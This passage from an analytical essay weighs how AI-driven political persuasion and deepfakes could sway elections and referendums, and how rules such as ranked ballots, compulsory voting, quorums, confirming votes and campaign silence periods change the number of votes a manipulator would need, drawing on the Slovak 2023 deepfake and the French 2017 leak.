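Whether Russia influenced the election is a separate dispute. Romania's prosecutor general said in September 2025 that it had, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). OSW, a Polish research centre, found that the state had failed to credibly link Georgescu to the Kremlin or his funding to Russia. In the United States, Republican members of the House of Representatives published a report that cited TikTok documents to question the need for the annulment, and they accused the European Commission of interfering instead. The Commission called the allegations "pure nonsense", according to Nuttall's *US Republicans accuse European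 Commission of election interference* (2026). Two years after the ruling, Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) observed that Romanians still lacked a convincing explanation based on clear evidence, and that each camp had settled on its own explanation.

Annulling an election can correct a manipulated decision, but it also cancels honest votes. The court discarded 9.4 million votes, including those of honest Georgescu voters, without establishing that manipulation had changed the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later concluded that courts should cancel elections only in "extraordinary situations", according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. Holding the runoff might have been a gentler correction, since it would have left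 the judgment to voters who by then knew about the allegations. It would also have risked electing Georgescu before investigators had finished.

### Winning on second choices

Ranked ballots combine the rounds into a single vote. In instant-runoff voting, the usual version for electing one person, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots.

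*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 480 voters. Candidate A has devoted supporters, but most of the other voters rank A last or not at all.

| Candidate | First choices | After C's elimination |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 230 |
| B | 170 | 240 |
| C | 130 | eliminated |

Fifty of C's voters ranked A next, 70 ranked B next, and ten ranked nobody else. A would have won under plurality voting but loses once these votes transfer. In Maine's 2nd congressional district in 2018, Bruce Poliquin similarly led by about 2,000 first choices but lost to Jared Golden by about 3,500 votes after transfers.

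The ranked ballot changes the winner in this example but doesn't make the result any harder to overturn. Six voters could defeat A under plurality by switching to B, and six could defeat B under instant-runoff voting by switching to A. A campaign for A could also persuade six of C's supporters to rank A second instead of B, which may be easier because they wouldn't have to give up their favorite.

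Ranked ballots protect against vote-splitting. Suppose A has 460,000 votes, B has 480,000 and C has 60,000, and supporters of B and C agree on most issues. Under plurality, a campaign for A can win by persuading 20,001 of B's voters to switch to C, a candidate they probably already like. With ranked ballots, most of those votes would return to B when C was eliminated, and B would still win.

The order of elimination creates a different weakness. In the 480-voter example, C would beat either A or B head to head but is eliminated first. If 21 of B's voters switched to C, B would be eliminated instead and C would win. In Alaska's special election for the House of Representatives in August 2022, the ballots indicated that Nick Begich, a Republican, would have beaten either of his two main opponents head to head, but he came third on first choices and the Democrat Mary Peltola won.

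Voters also take advice on how to rank candidates. When Poliquin ran again in 2022, he suggested that supporters rank him several times on the same ballot. *Case study*, published by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting, found that nearly one in four did so, although the repeat rankings could not help him. Australian parties hand out cards that suggest a complete ranking. A chatbot could give similar advice in private, which rivals would find harder to answer.

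### Do ranked ballots calm politics?

Candidates who need second-choice votes have a reason not to insult their rivals' supporters. If that made politics less hostile, it might also make voters more willing to listen to the other side.

*Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric* (Huet-Vaughn and Hou, 2026) provides the best evidence on campaign tone. The study compared 19 American places that adopted ranked ballots with neighboring cities that did not, using a language model to classify the tone of 1,792 statements that candidates had written for local voter guides. Adopting ranked ballots significantly reduced negative statements, and candidates expressed less annoyance at opponents or the status quo and more civic enthusiasm.

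But voter guides are usually polite, and candidates may behave differently in advertisements or debates. The study also left out places that had adopted ranked ballots and then abandoned them, as well as federal elections in Maine and Alaska. Brookings reports more civil campaigns and more centrist candidates where ranked voting was used in 2022, but IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting* describes the wider research on civility as mixed.

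Voters do not necessarily become calmer when candidates do. Huet-Vaughn and Hou also ran an online experiment in which 750 people voted for a fictional governor under either plurality or ranked rules, and arranged for everyone's favorite to lose. People who had ranked the winner second felt no less negatively about that candidate than people who had voted under plurality.

The evidence on whether instant-runoff voting elects moderates depends heavily on what researchers assume about voters. McCune and colleagues describe earlier simulations by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, which used American survey data and four candidates per election, as in Alaska. Instant-runoff winners were much further from the median voter than winners under Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, suggesting that instant-runoff voting was a poor remedy for polarization.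 But when McCune and colleagues allowed for voters who rank only some of the candidates, the difference largely disappeared, partly because the Condorcet winners became less moderate.

Australia avoids incomplete rankings in elections to its lower house by requiring voters to number every candidate. It adopted ranked ballots in 1918 and compulsory voting in 1924. The two changes came so close together, and so long ago, that it is hard to tell whether ranked ballots have reduced polarization there, or to credit either change for the tone of Australian politics today.

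### When everyone has to vote

Compulsory voting makes turning out a legal duty, usually enforced with a small fine (20 Australian dollars in Australia's federal elections). It mainly obstructs campaigns that try to change who votes. A discouraging message is less likely to keep people home if they face a fine, and campaigns have fewer nonvoting supporters to mobilize.

Turnout in Australia rose from just under 60 percent in 1922 to over 91 percent in 1925, the first federal election with compulsory voting. In a region with a million eligible voters, a rise from 60 to 90 percent would cut the number of non-voters from 400,000 to 100,000. That would leave fewer people for AI to mobilize, which could matter because AI has already proved good at getting supporters to sign petitions. A campaign could still urge opposing voters to cast blank ballots, but they would have to travel to the polling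 place.

Compulsory voting does well at limiting manipulation without limiting honest argument. It removes most of the effect of tricking opponents into staying home, but campaigns can still try to change their minds.

The drawback of compulsory voting is that it brings in people who would otherwise have ignored the election. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) compared Austrian states that had the rule at different times. The rule raised turnout by roughly ten points, and the additional voters tended to be less partisan, less interested in politics and less informed, but the study found no effect on election results. In Australia, Anthony Fowler's *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013) estimates that the rule raised turnout by 24 points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10. So the additional voters sometimes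 change who wins, but neither result shows how easily a campaign can persuade them.

Earlier evidence from American campaigns is mixed on this point. Persuasion works better in contests where voters know less, but independents seem to respond to advertisements about as much as partisans.

Compulsory voting can make a result easier to overturn if the voters it adds are easier to persuade. For example, in a region where 600,000 people vote voluntarily, it might bring in another 300,000. If a campaign reached one in ten people in each group, and changed the votes of 1 percent of the regular voters it reached and 3 percent of the new ones, its gain would rise from 600 votes to 1,500. If the leader's percentage lead stayed the same, the lead in votes would grow by only half.

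But uninterested people may also be harder to reach. If the campaign reached only one in thirty of the new voters, it would gain 900 votes, and the result would be exactly as hard to overturn as under voluntary voting. Their inattention protects them well against text messages and advertisements. It may protect them less against a chatbot they already use for other things, although such hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment.

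## Are referendums and citizens' initiatives the easiest target?

Voters are easier to persuade on a ballot question than in a contest between well-known candidates, but referendums are still not easy to capture. A campaign for a new law has to get it onto the ballot and then win over voters, who tend to reject changes they are unsure about. Close votes on obscure subjects are probably the most vulnerable, and a manipulator will usually find it easier to defeat a measure than to pass one.

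### One question, one count

A national referendum has no safe or marginal districts, so the number of votes needed to change the result depends only on the overall margin. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by about 1.27 million votes, so reversing the result would have required about 635,000 people to switch sides. A few months later, Colombians rejected a peace agreement by 53,894 votes. It would have passed if 26,948 people had switched sides.

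Party loyalty influences votes on ballot questions less than votes for candidates, as the American elections of November 3, 2026 showed. Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026) quotes the journalist David Weigel, who reported that Democrats swept the elections but many liberal initiatives failed and conservative proposals passed. Some people must have voted for Democrats and against policies that Democrats favor. They may have judged the policies independently, or the other side may have campaigned well.

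A referendum doesn't put anyone in office whom voters could remove at the next election, but how much this matters depends on whether the result is binding. After Colombian voters rejected the peace agreement, the government renegotiated it, and Congress approved the new version within two months. In California, lawmakers generally can't change a law that voters passed by initiative without asking the voters again.

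### The Massachusetts experiment

Lin and colleagues found their largest effect on a ballot question, Massachusetts's Question 4 in 2024, which would have legalized and regulated some psychedelic drugs. Before the vote, 501 people rated their support from 0 to 100 and then talked with an AI. People with strong views got either an AI that argued against their position or a control conversation. Everyone else got an AI that argued for one side or the other.

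| Support beforehand | People | Comparison | Difference afterwards (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | "Yes" AI and control | 14.8 points towards yes (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | "Yes" AI and "no" AI | 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | 209 | "No" AI and control | 5.6 points towards no (2.3 to 8.9) |

If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved the middle group by about 11 points. The effect in the presidential race was about 1.5 points, although that figure included committed partisans.

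Few people with strong views would have changed their vote. Someone who starts below 20 and moves up 15 points is still a "no" voter. Most of the votes at stake were in the middle group, which made up 39 percent of the sample.

The persuasion also affected views on legalizing drugs in general, where the middle group ended up 8.9 points apart. It had no detectable effect on views about cannabis, which Massachusetts had legalized years earlier. Perhaps people had already made up their minds about cannabis, or the AI rarely discussed it.

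The result for this one obscure measure fits a wider pattern. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the least politically informed people in this research were the most persuadable. In a later experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved a hypothetical vote on basic income by 21 points. But both questions were unfamiliar to most people, so the findings may not generalize to all referendums. Persuasion in a referendum on abortion or on leaving the European Union, where most voters already have a view, might work more as it does in a presidential race.

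The study's setting is another reason for caution. In the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that the study did not measure real behavior. The sample also favored Question 4 more than the electorate did. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents two to one, but Massachusetts rejected the measure by about 57 percent to 43. The paper reports a follow-up survey only for the presidential experiment, so we don't know how long the effect on views of Question 4 lasted.

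Although Question 4 was an easy subject for persuasion, the actual result would have been hard to reverse because about 230,000 voters would have had to switch. Even if an AI changed the votes of 10% of the people it talked to, it would have had to talk to 2.3 million people, about two-thirds of everyone who voted.

### Altman's argument

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman focuses less on any single vote than on what happens when anyone can start one. He argues that citizens' initiatives can act as "safety valves" because they let people press a grievance between elections instead of protesting in the streets. But they only do so where citizens hear competing arguments and unions, charities and community groups are strong enough to contest a bad proposal.

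Altman expects cheaper drafting and organizing to make initiatives more frequent, while AI weakens both conditions. A model can find likely signers and direct volunteers to them. Fake supporters can create an impression of momentum that attracts real ones. During the campaign, each voter hears a different case for the proposal, so opponents have no common debate to join. A union or charity that needs weeks to agree on a position can't keep up. At worst, the result is a "permanent plebiscite", in which a country keeps putting decisions to a public vote with nothing to slow them down.

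Altman presents this as a warning, and his evidence for the AI part is thin. Two of his real cases are Qatar's referendum of November 2024, in which 90.6 percent approved ending elections to the legislature, and Hungary's 2025 consultation on Ukraine's membership of the European Union. Governments, not citizens, initiated both and held them within weeks of announcing them, so they illustrate the danger of a rushed vote better than the danger of AI.

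He also expects personalized messages to be "vastly more effective" than broadcast ones, but in the largest AI experiments, personalization added less than half a point on average. His worry about the loss of a common debate doesn't depend on personalization, because opponents can't answer a claim they never see.

### Are initiatives getting cheaper and more common?

So far, initiatives are not getting cheaper. Ballotpedia's *2024 ballot initiatives reach record-high cost per signature* (2024) reports that American campaigns spent an average of $14.87 for each signature they needed in 2024, up from $12.97 in 2022. The 2017 average was higher, at $15.40, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*. Winger's *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners* (2026) notes that the going rate for one signature in California reached $15 in 2026.

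A citizens' initiative to pass a new California law needs 546,651 valid signatures within 180 days, and volunteers almost never collect that many, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*. At $15 each, the signatures would cost $8.2 million. The lawyers' fees that AI might save are small by comparison.

In the British petition experiments, an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points. If a campaign paid $3.68 per conversation, the price in Chen and colleagues' advertising trial, each additional signature would cost $19 to $29, more than a paid collector charges. The average cost per signature would be lower, since some people would have signed without persuasion. But those petitions were online, while California's collectors use paper, so Altman's prediction is more plausible where the law accepts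 online signatures.

The number of initiatives shows no clear trend either. American states voted on 43 citizen-initiated measures in 2020 (Ballotpedia, *Ballot measure signature costs, 2020*), 30 in 2022 and 57 in 2024. In 2026 they voted on 164 measures of all kinds, close to the average of 161 for even-numbered years since 2010 (Ballotpedia, *2026 ballot measures*). Early that year, Massachusetts was heading for a record number of initiatives. But South Dakota had no citizen-initiated laws on its ballot for the first time since 1976, and *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won't make it onto the November ballot* (Maldonado, 2026) found only one Oregon petition on track.

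It may simply be too early. Several states have also made petitioning harder, which could hide an effect of AI.

The filter that Altman fears losing may already be gone, at least in Colorado. Slevin (2026) reports in *Colorado ballot questions, meant to keep special interests in check* that signatures for one measure there cost between $1 million and $3 million. "You basically just write a check," says Steve Fenberg, a former president of the state senate. If money decides which proposals reach the ballot, cheaper drafting and organizing might help poor groups more than rich ones.

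### Money and the habit of voting no

Ordinary campaigning seems able to change the result of a ballot measure, unlike most late campaigning in general elections. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton studied a political group's 2008 mailings to about 18 percent of Oregon households, in precincts chosen at random. The mailings moved votes both for and against initiatives, and the results suggested that two initiatives would have passed if the group had not opposed them. Earlier studies had conflicting findings on whether campaign spending could pass a measure, only defeat one, or do neither.

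Money doesn't guarantee a "yes". Rodas and Gross (2026), in *Voters Reject Industry-Backed Ballot Measures With Big Environmental Stakes*, report that voters rejected several industry-backed measures in November 2026. A proposal that threatens rich people also attracts well-funded opposition. Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America*, found that opponents of Proposition 40, a one-time wealth tax, had raised $140.5 million, while its supporters had raised $33.2 million. An obscure measure is a better target because it may attract no organized opposition.

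Support for an initiative often shrinks as the vote approaches, because people who are unsure tend to prefer what they already have. According to Slevin, Colorado's voters have passed 36 percent of the 256 citizen-initiated questions on their ballots in over a century, compared with nearly 60 percent of those that lawmakers referred. Some of the gap probably reflects differences in the quality of the proposals.

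This habit makes a measure easier to defeat than to pass. An opponent only has to create doubt, and a false claim can do that as well as a true one. But the Massachusetts experiment does not support the idea that AI argues more persuasively for "no". Strong opponents moved further towards "yes" than strong supporters moved towards "no", although the difference may have been due to chance.

Switzerland has the longest record of frequent national votes. Citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months, and voters have accepted only about one in ten of these proposals since 1891. Parliament can put a counterproposal beside the initiative, and the vote usually comes years after the campaign began. Some results have still been very close. In 2014 an initiative to limit immigration passed by fewer than 20,000 votes out of 2.9 million, so it would have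 failed if 10,000 of its supporters had voted no.

The Swiss record is somewhat reassuring on Altman's main point, because it suggests that frequent initiatives need not destabilize a country with strong parties, associations and a slow procedure. It is much weaker evidence of how that system would cope with AI, because nearly all of the votes took place before persuasive chatbots existed.

### Changing the number of votes needed

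Suppose a million people vote on a measure. The table shows the smallest number of people who would have to change what they do to block a measure with 54 percent support, or to pass one with 46 percent.

| Rule | To block at 54 percent | To pass at 46 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 40,000 | 40,001 |
| 60 percent supermajority | 0 (it has already failed) | 140,000 |
| Majority of voters and of provinces | 500 | at least 40,001 |
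| Simple majority, half the electorate must vote | 20,001 (by staying home) | 40,001 |
| Simple majority, a quarter of the electorate must vote yes | 40,000 | 40,001 |

A **supermajority** requirement makes any measure, good or bad, much harder to pass, so it protects the status quo. In 2024, about 57 percent of Florida's voters supported an amendment protecting abortion rights, but it failed because the state requires 60 percent. Florida's voters had adopted that requirement in 2006 with less than 58 percent. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* describes a proposal that would require any initiative imposing a supermajority to pass by that same margin.

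A supermajority rule also shifts the greatest danger from votes near 50 percent to votes near the higher threshold. If one million people vote under a 60 percent rule, 10,001 voters who switch sides can block a measure that had 61 percent support.

American voters don't seem to want this protection. In November 2026, proposals to require 60 percent of the vote for some constitutional amendments lost by double digits in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*). Californians also rejected a two-thirds requirement for certain local taxes (Yu, 2026, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*). Sabino notes that much of the pressure to restrict initiatives comes from Republican lawmakers in states where voters had expanded abortion rights or public health insurance, so fear of manipulation is not the usual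 motive.

A **double majority** rule requires a measure to win both the overall vote and a majority of regions. For example, Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of the cantons. The table assumes ten provinces with 100,000 voters each, so the measure must win six provinces. It wins exactly six, the closest by 50,500 to 49,500. If 500 people in that province switch to No, the province ties and the measure fails.

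So a double majority has the same weakness as plurality districts, but only the side that wants change to fail can exploit it. It also favors small regions, since each counts as much as a large one. In 2020 a Swiss initiative on corporate responsibility won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Missouri's lawmakers proposed a more extreme version, which would require a majority in every congressional district. The state has eight districts, so if turnout were equal across them, a little over 6 percent of voters could block an amendment that everyone else supported.

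The strongest argument for a double majority is that a reform should have broad support across the country. But the rule protects only against persuasion in favor of a measure, and anyone who wants to block one has far fewer people to persuade.

### Winning by staying home

A **turnout quorum** makes a result valid only if enough people vote. It is meant to stop a small, committed minority from deciding for everyone. In the table, 1.96 million people are eligible and a million vote, a turnout of 51 percent. Opponents could try to win over 40,000 supporters, but they would do better to ask 20,001 of their own 460,000 voters to stay home. Turnout then falls just below half, and the measure fails even though 54 percent of the original million voters support it.

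Low turnout has repeatedly defeated referendums in Italy, where more than half the electorate must vote for a referendum to repeal a law. Church leaders urged Catholics to abstain from a 2005 vote on fertility treatment, and only about a quarter of voters took part. In June 2025, five proposals on labor law and citizenship won majorities but failed because turnout was only about 30 percent.

Asking people who already agree with you not to vote is probably among the easiest tasks for a chatbot. A quorum can also weaken the secret ballot, because when one side boycotts, anyone seen at the polling station reveals how they are likely to vote. Compulsory voting would remove most of the problem.

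A better version sets a minimum for "yes" votes. If a quarter of the electorate must approve, the measure in the table needs 490,000 "yes" votes and has 540,000. Opponents gain nothing by staying home, so they have to persuade as many people as they would under a simple majority. A small minority still can't pass a law when few others vote. If the minimum is too high, it can also block popular measures. In 1979 nearly 52 percent of those who voted in Scotland supported a Scottish assembly, but the proposal failed because those supporters made up only a third of the electorate.

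### Information, time and a second vote

Other safeguards leave the number of pivotal votes alone and make each vote harder to move, or harder to keep.

Many places send every voter an **official booklet** containing a measure's text and arguments from both sides. A booklet could also carry the warning about AI that Orchinik and Rand tested, so voters would see it whether or not campaigns chose to show it. If half of voters read the warning and it again cut the AI's effect roughly in half, the average effect would fall by about a quarter, and a campaign would need to reach about a third more people to get the same result. This estimate is optimistic because people in the experiments read the warning just before the conversation, not weeks earlier.

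Whoever writes the voter information booklet has an advantage. In 2016 Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples after the government told them that about 80,000 two-income couples were paying too much, when the real number was about 454,000. Switzerland's highest court annulled the vote, but not until 2019. Having each side write its own arguments reduces this risk, and some places have tried having a panel of randomly chosen citizens summarize the measure.

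Altman proposes a compulsory **waiting period** between the day an initiative qualifies and the day of the vote, with time reserved for moderated debate. California already certifies measures at least 131 days before the election. If a viral campaign had changed 100,000 votes by the day a measure qualified, between 14,000 and 40,000 of those changes might remain four months later, judging by how AI persuasion fades. That would be too few to pass the measure that starts at 46 percent. But the campaign can save its money for the final weeks, when the waiting period no longer helps. The main benefit is probably that opponents have time to organize and journalists can find out who is paying. The drawback is that the waiting period also delays honest campaigns with an urgent case.

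A **second, confirming vote** deals with late persuasion more directly. Nevada requires voters to approve a constitutional initiative at two successive general elections, so opponents can defeat it by winning either one. The campaign that needs 40,001 extra votes needs them both times, and if only 14 percent of the first effect lasts until the second election, it must win about 34,400 of them again.

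Requiring a measure to pass two separate votes is the only safeguard here that might filter out manipulation instead of just obstructing change. Suppose a measure that depends on a burst of misleading messages has a 50 percent chance of passing each vote, while one with steady support has a 90 percent chance. If the two votes are independent, requiring both lowers the first measure's chance of passing to 25 percent and the second's to 81 percent. But the rule selects for lasting support, and the effects of honest persuasion fade too, so a good proposal that has only just won people over could also fail.

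Nevadans approved open primaries and ranked ballots with 53 percent of the vote in 2022, then rejected the same measure with 53 percent against it in 2024. Under most states' rules, the first vote would have been enough to adopt the measure.

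## Do campaign silence periods help?

Silence periods probably help a little against late advertising, because much of an advertisement's effect fades within days. They help less against AI conversations, if the effects of those conversations last as long as the experiments suggest. They can also backfire when a false story appears after campaigning has ended, because the politicians and broadcasters who could answer it are the most likely to obey the law.

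### The rules in four countries

Silence periods are meant to give voters time to think without pressure and to stop anyone from making an accusation so late that its target can't reply. Most last a day or two, but countries differ in whom they restrict and how heavily they punish violations.

| Country | When | What the law bans | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The day before the vote and voting day | Leaflets, meetings, mass phone calls, electronic campaign messages to the public, polls | Fines of €3,750 for campaigning and €75,000 for publishing polls |
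| India | The 48 hours before polls close | Public meetings, election material on television and similar media, opinion polls | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Poland | The day before the vote and voting day | All campaigning, including online, and polls | Fines of up to 5,000 zloty for campaigning and up to 1 million for publishing polls |
| Slovakia | The two days before the vote and voting day | Party campaigning, polls, and broadcast or print coverage that favors or harms a party | Fines of up to €300,000 for parties and €10,000 for publishers |

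The French Electoral Code also forbids candidates to raise a new point of controversy too late for their opponents to answer it before the campaign ends. India's silence rule, from the Representation of the People Act of 1951, does not cover newspapers and applies only where people are about to vote. The 2024 general election took place in seven phases over six weeks, so voters in a silent district could watch rallies from districts that were still campaigning.

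Poland's campaign silence applies to private individuals as well as parties. Polish social media users have long evaded the ban on polls by sharing leaked exit-poll figures disguised as vegetable prices at an imaginary market.

The Slovak rules in the table come from the spring 2022 version of the campaign act in Zbierka zákonov Slovenskej republiky (2014), the official collection of laws. The ban on coverage exempts internet broadcasting. International IDEA's *Do any other restrictions on online media advertisement (beyond limits) exist*, drawing on election observers' findings from 2019, reports that Slovakia did not regulate online campaigning apart from the ban on polls. An older version of the law, the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Act on election campaign* (2014), also set fines of €300 to €1,000 for anyone who supported or attacked a party in a public place after the campaign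 had ended.

Some countries are stricter with individuals. In Cyprus, anyone who handed out flyers or hung a banner on the last weekend of the 2026 parliamentary campaign faced up to a year in prison, according to Politis' *Campaign Ban Enforced for Legislative Election Weekend* (2026).

### How much fades in two days?

Suppose a persuasive effect fades at a steady rate and 40 percent of it remains after 30 days, roughly as in the one-month follow-ups of AI conversations. The effect would lose about 3 percent of its remaining strength each day, so a two-day silence period would remove about 6 percent of it. If the effect instead halved every two days, the same period would remove half of it.

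| How fast the effect fades | Lost in two days | Extra people a campaign must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent remains after 30 days | 6% | 6% |
| Halves every 11 days | 12% | 13% |
| Halves every 4 days | 29% | 41% |
| Halves every 2 days | 50% | 100% |
| Halves every day | 75% | 300% |

In the earlier example of a region with a million voters, a campaign changed 5,000 votes and needed 1,501 to win. If it changed them just before a two-day silence, about 4,700 would last until polling day if the effect faded at the slowest rate, and 2,500 if it halved every two days. The campaign would win in both cases, but it would lose if the effect halved every day, because only 1,250 would remain.

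Studies of television advertising suggest that effects can fade this fast. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign in Texas in January 2006. They randomized when the advertisements started in 18 media markets and how often they ran, and interviewers telephoned voters every day. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points better in weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Because the estimates are weekly, they don't show how much of the effect remained after two days.

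*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) examined shorter intervals by matching daily advertising in the 75 largest American media markets to about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign. It estimated that the effect of an advertisement halved in about four days, though estimates ranged from two to 11 days depending on the mathematical curve fitted. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, advertisements had a larger immediate effect, but it halved in one or two days, and there was no detectable long-term effect.

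By these estimates, two quiet days would remove about 29 percent of a presidential advertisement's effect and 50 to 75 percent in less prominent races. That helps, because voters are easier to persuade in the less prominent races. But the benefit applies only to last-minute messages. In 2000, advertisements from the last week accounted for about half of the effect that survived to election day. The other half came from the previous five weeks, and a silence period would have done little to reduce it.

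It is unclear whether the effects of AI conversations fade in the same way. The follow-ups in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and by Hackenburg and colleagues came too late to show what happens in the first two days. How much a silence period helps depends heavily on whether the effect fades at a steady rate. Suppose 60 percent of the effect is temporary and halves every two days, while the other 40 percent is permanent. About 40 percent remains after a month, but two quiet days remove 30 percent, instead of the 6 percent expected at a steady rate.

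There are some signs that persuasive effects fade early. In the experiments reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with an AI made people feel more warmly towards the other party, but most of that effect was gone after a week. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues also asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear evidence that the effect grew over time. That could be because the effect of each message faded before the next arrived, or because the effect was too small to track. Neither study measured votes for a candidate.

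### Does silence favor honest arguments?

A campaign silence period might slightly favor considered judgments over impressions, which is a reasonable argument for having one. Hill and colleagues distinguish between people who form an opinion from whatever they happen to remember and people who weigh a message when they receive it. The first kind of opinion disappears with the memory, while the second can last after the person has forgotten the message, so a silence period should weaken the first kind more.

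Careful thought doesn't guarantee accuracy, which weakens this argument. Discussing a false claim with a chatbot for nine minutes may leave someone with a lasting opinion, while the effect of a truthful poster may soon fade. A silence period also stops honest campaigns from reminding people of good arguments. It favors persuasion with lasting effects, and how long the effects last is probably only loosely related to whether the persuasion was honest.

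### A fake recording in Slovakia

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023 became the standard example of what can go wrong with a silence period. As the Slovak act was worded, the period ran from the start of Thursday, September 28 until the polls closed on Saturday night, nearly three days.

At 10:04 that Thursday morning, according to the file's metadata, someone created a video lasting a little over two minutes. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia (PS), and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. AI-generated versions of their voices discussed buying votes from the Roma minority. IPI's *Fake voices of Europe* reconstructs what happened next:

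- At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, posted the video on Telegram. He had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha".
- At 3:05 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook.
- At 3:58 p.m. Denník N posted that it was a hoax, and at 4:41 p.m. the police warned of manipulated recordings.
- At 9:51 p.m. the news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner, Meta, published a full analysis.

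Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reports an AFP fact-checker's estimate that the video had more than 100,000 views. About half came from Marček's posts. Facebook labelled the video false but left it up, and it also stayed on Telegram. There was at least one other fake, in which Šimečka seemed to announce that he would raise the price of beer. Levine and Savoia (2023), in *Slovakia's election deepfakes show how AI could be a danger*, say the far-right party Republika posted it.

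The silence period did not prevent a rebuttal. The newspaper answered less than an hour after the video reached Facebook, and both victims denied that the conversation took place. The law mainly restricted broadcasters and print publishers, who could be fined for coverage that helped or harmed a party. A television report clearing Šimečka of fraud might have counted as help. Voters who had heard the rumor but didn't follow Denník N or the police online would have been less likely to hear that it was false.

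Outside groups could do little to help either. Before the vote, ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, noted that only the competing parties could campaign, even before the silence period began.

The rules seem to have been weaker against the people who spread the fake. Marček was a candidate, but his post was still up when Kőváry Sólymos published her article in November. In January 2024 the public prosecutor refused Tódová's request to open an investigation.

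### Did the recording change the result?

The recording probably didn't decide which party came first. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won 22.9 percent of the vote to PS's 18 percent, a lead of about 148,000 votes. To put Smer ahead, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters from PS to Smer. Even if each of the 100,000 known views was by a different PS supporter, that would be about three-quarters of them.

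A smaller shift could have changed who governed. Fico formed a coalition with the party Hlas and the nationalist SNS, which had cleared the 5 percent threshold by about 18,600 votes. Without SNS, Smer and Hlas would probably have fallen short of a majority. But for the recording to account for that margin, it would have had to move nearly one in five of its viewers to SNS, and nothing in it promoted the party.

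The claim that a fake swung the election rests largely on polls that had PS ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are also the wrong evidence, because they ask people how they have just voted, so an accurate one would already include any votes the recording changed. Before the election, Democracy Reporting International's *Parliamentary Elections in Slovakia and the Rule of Law* (2023) described the two parties as neck and neck, with Smer in the lead.

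De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to much older causes, including affinity for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. The recording may have confirmed what many listeners already thought.

They also warn against concluding that it had no effect. View counts leave out private messages and chain emails, and the politicians who shared the video lent it credibility. By contrast, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake helped Fico, but it describes its own analysis as speculative. Nobody surveyed the same voters before and after they heard the recording, so its effect can't be estimated precisely.

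### The French leak of 2017

France faced a similar incident six years earlier, and its silence period may have helped. On the evening of May 5, 2017, two days before the presidential runoff, anonymous accounts published about nine gigabytes of emails and documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Macron's team replied just before the ban on campaigning took effect at midnight, saying that the thieves had mixed false documents with real ones.

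On Saturday, the commission overseeing the presidential campaign asked the media not to publish the leaked material and warned that doing so could be a crime. Most large French news organizations held back. The hashtag #MacronLeaks spread widely on Twitter, at first mainly through accounts in the United States. France formally attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence in 2025.

Macron won by 66 percent to 34, so about five million voters would have had to switch to change the result. As in Slovakia, we can't infer from the outcome how many votes the operation changed.

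The difference is in how each story could reach the public. Journalists needed days to read nine gigabytes of French emails, and most voters would have learned about them only from newspapers and television, which the silence period restrained. Anyone could understand the Slovak recording in two minutes and forward it without a journalist's help. A silence period works best against material that depends on the established media to spread, unlike synthetic audio or a private conversation with an AI.

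If the emails had revealed serious wrongdoing, the same restraint would have kept French voters from learning about it until after they had chosen a president.

### Voters and senders the rules miss

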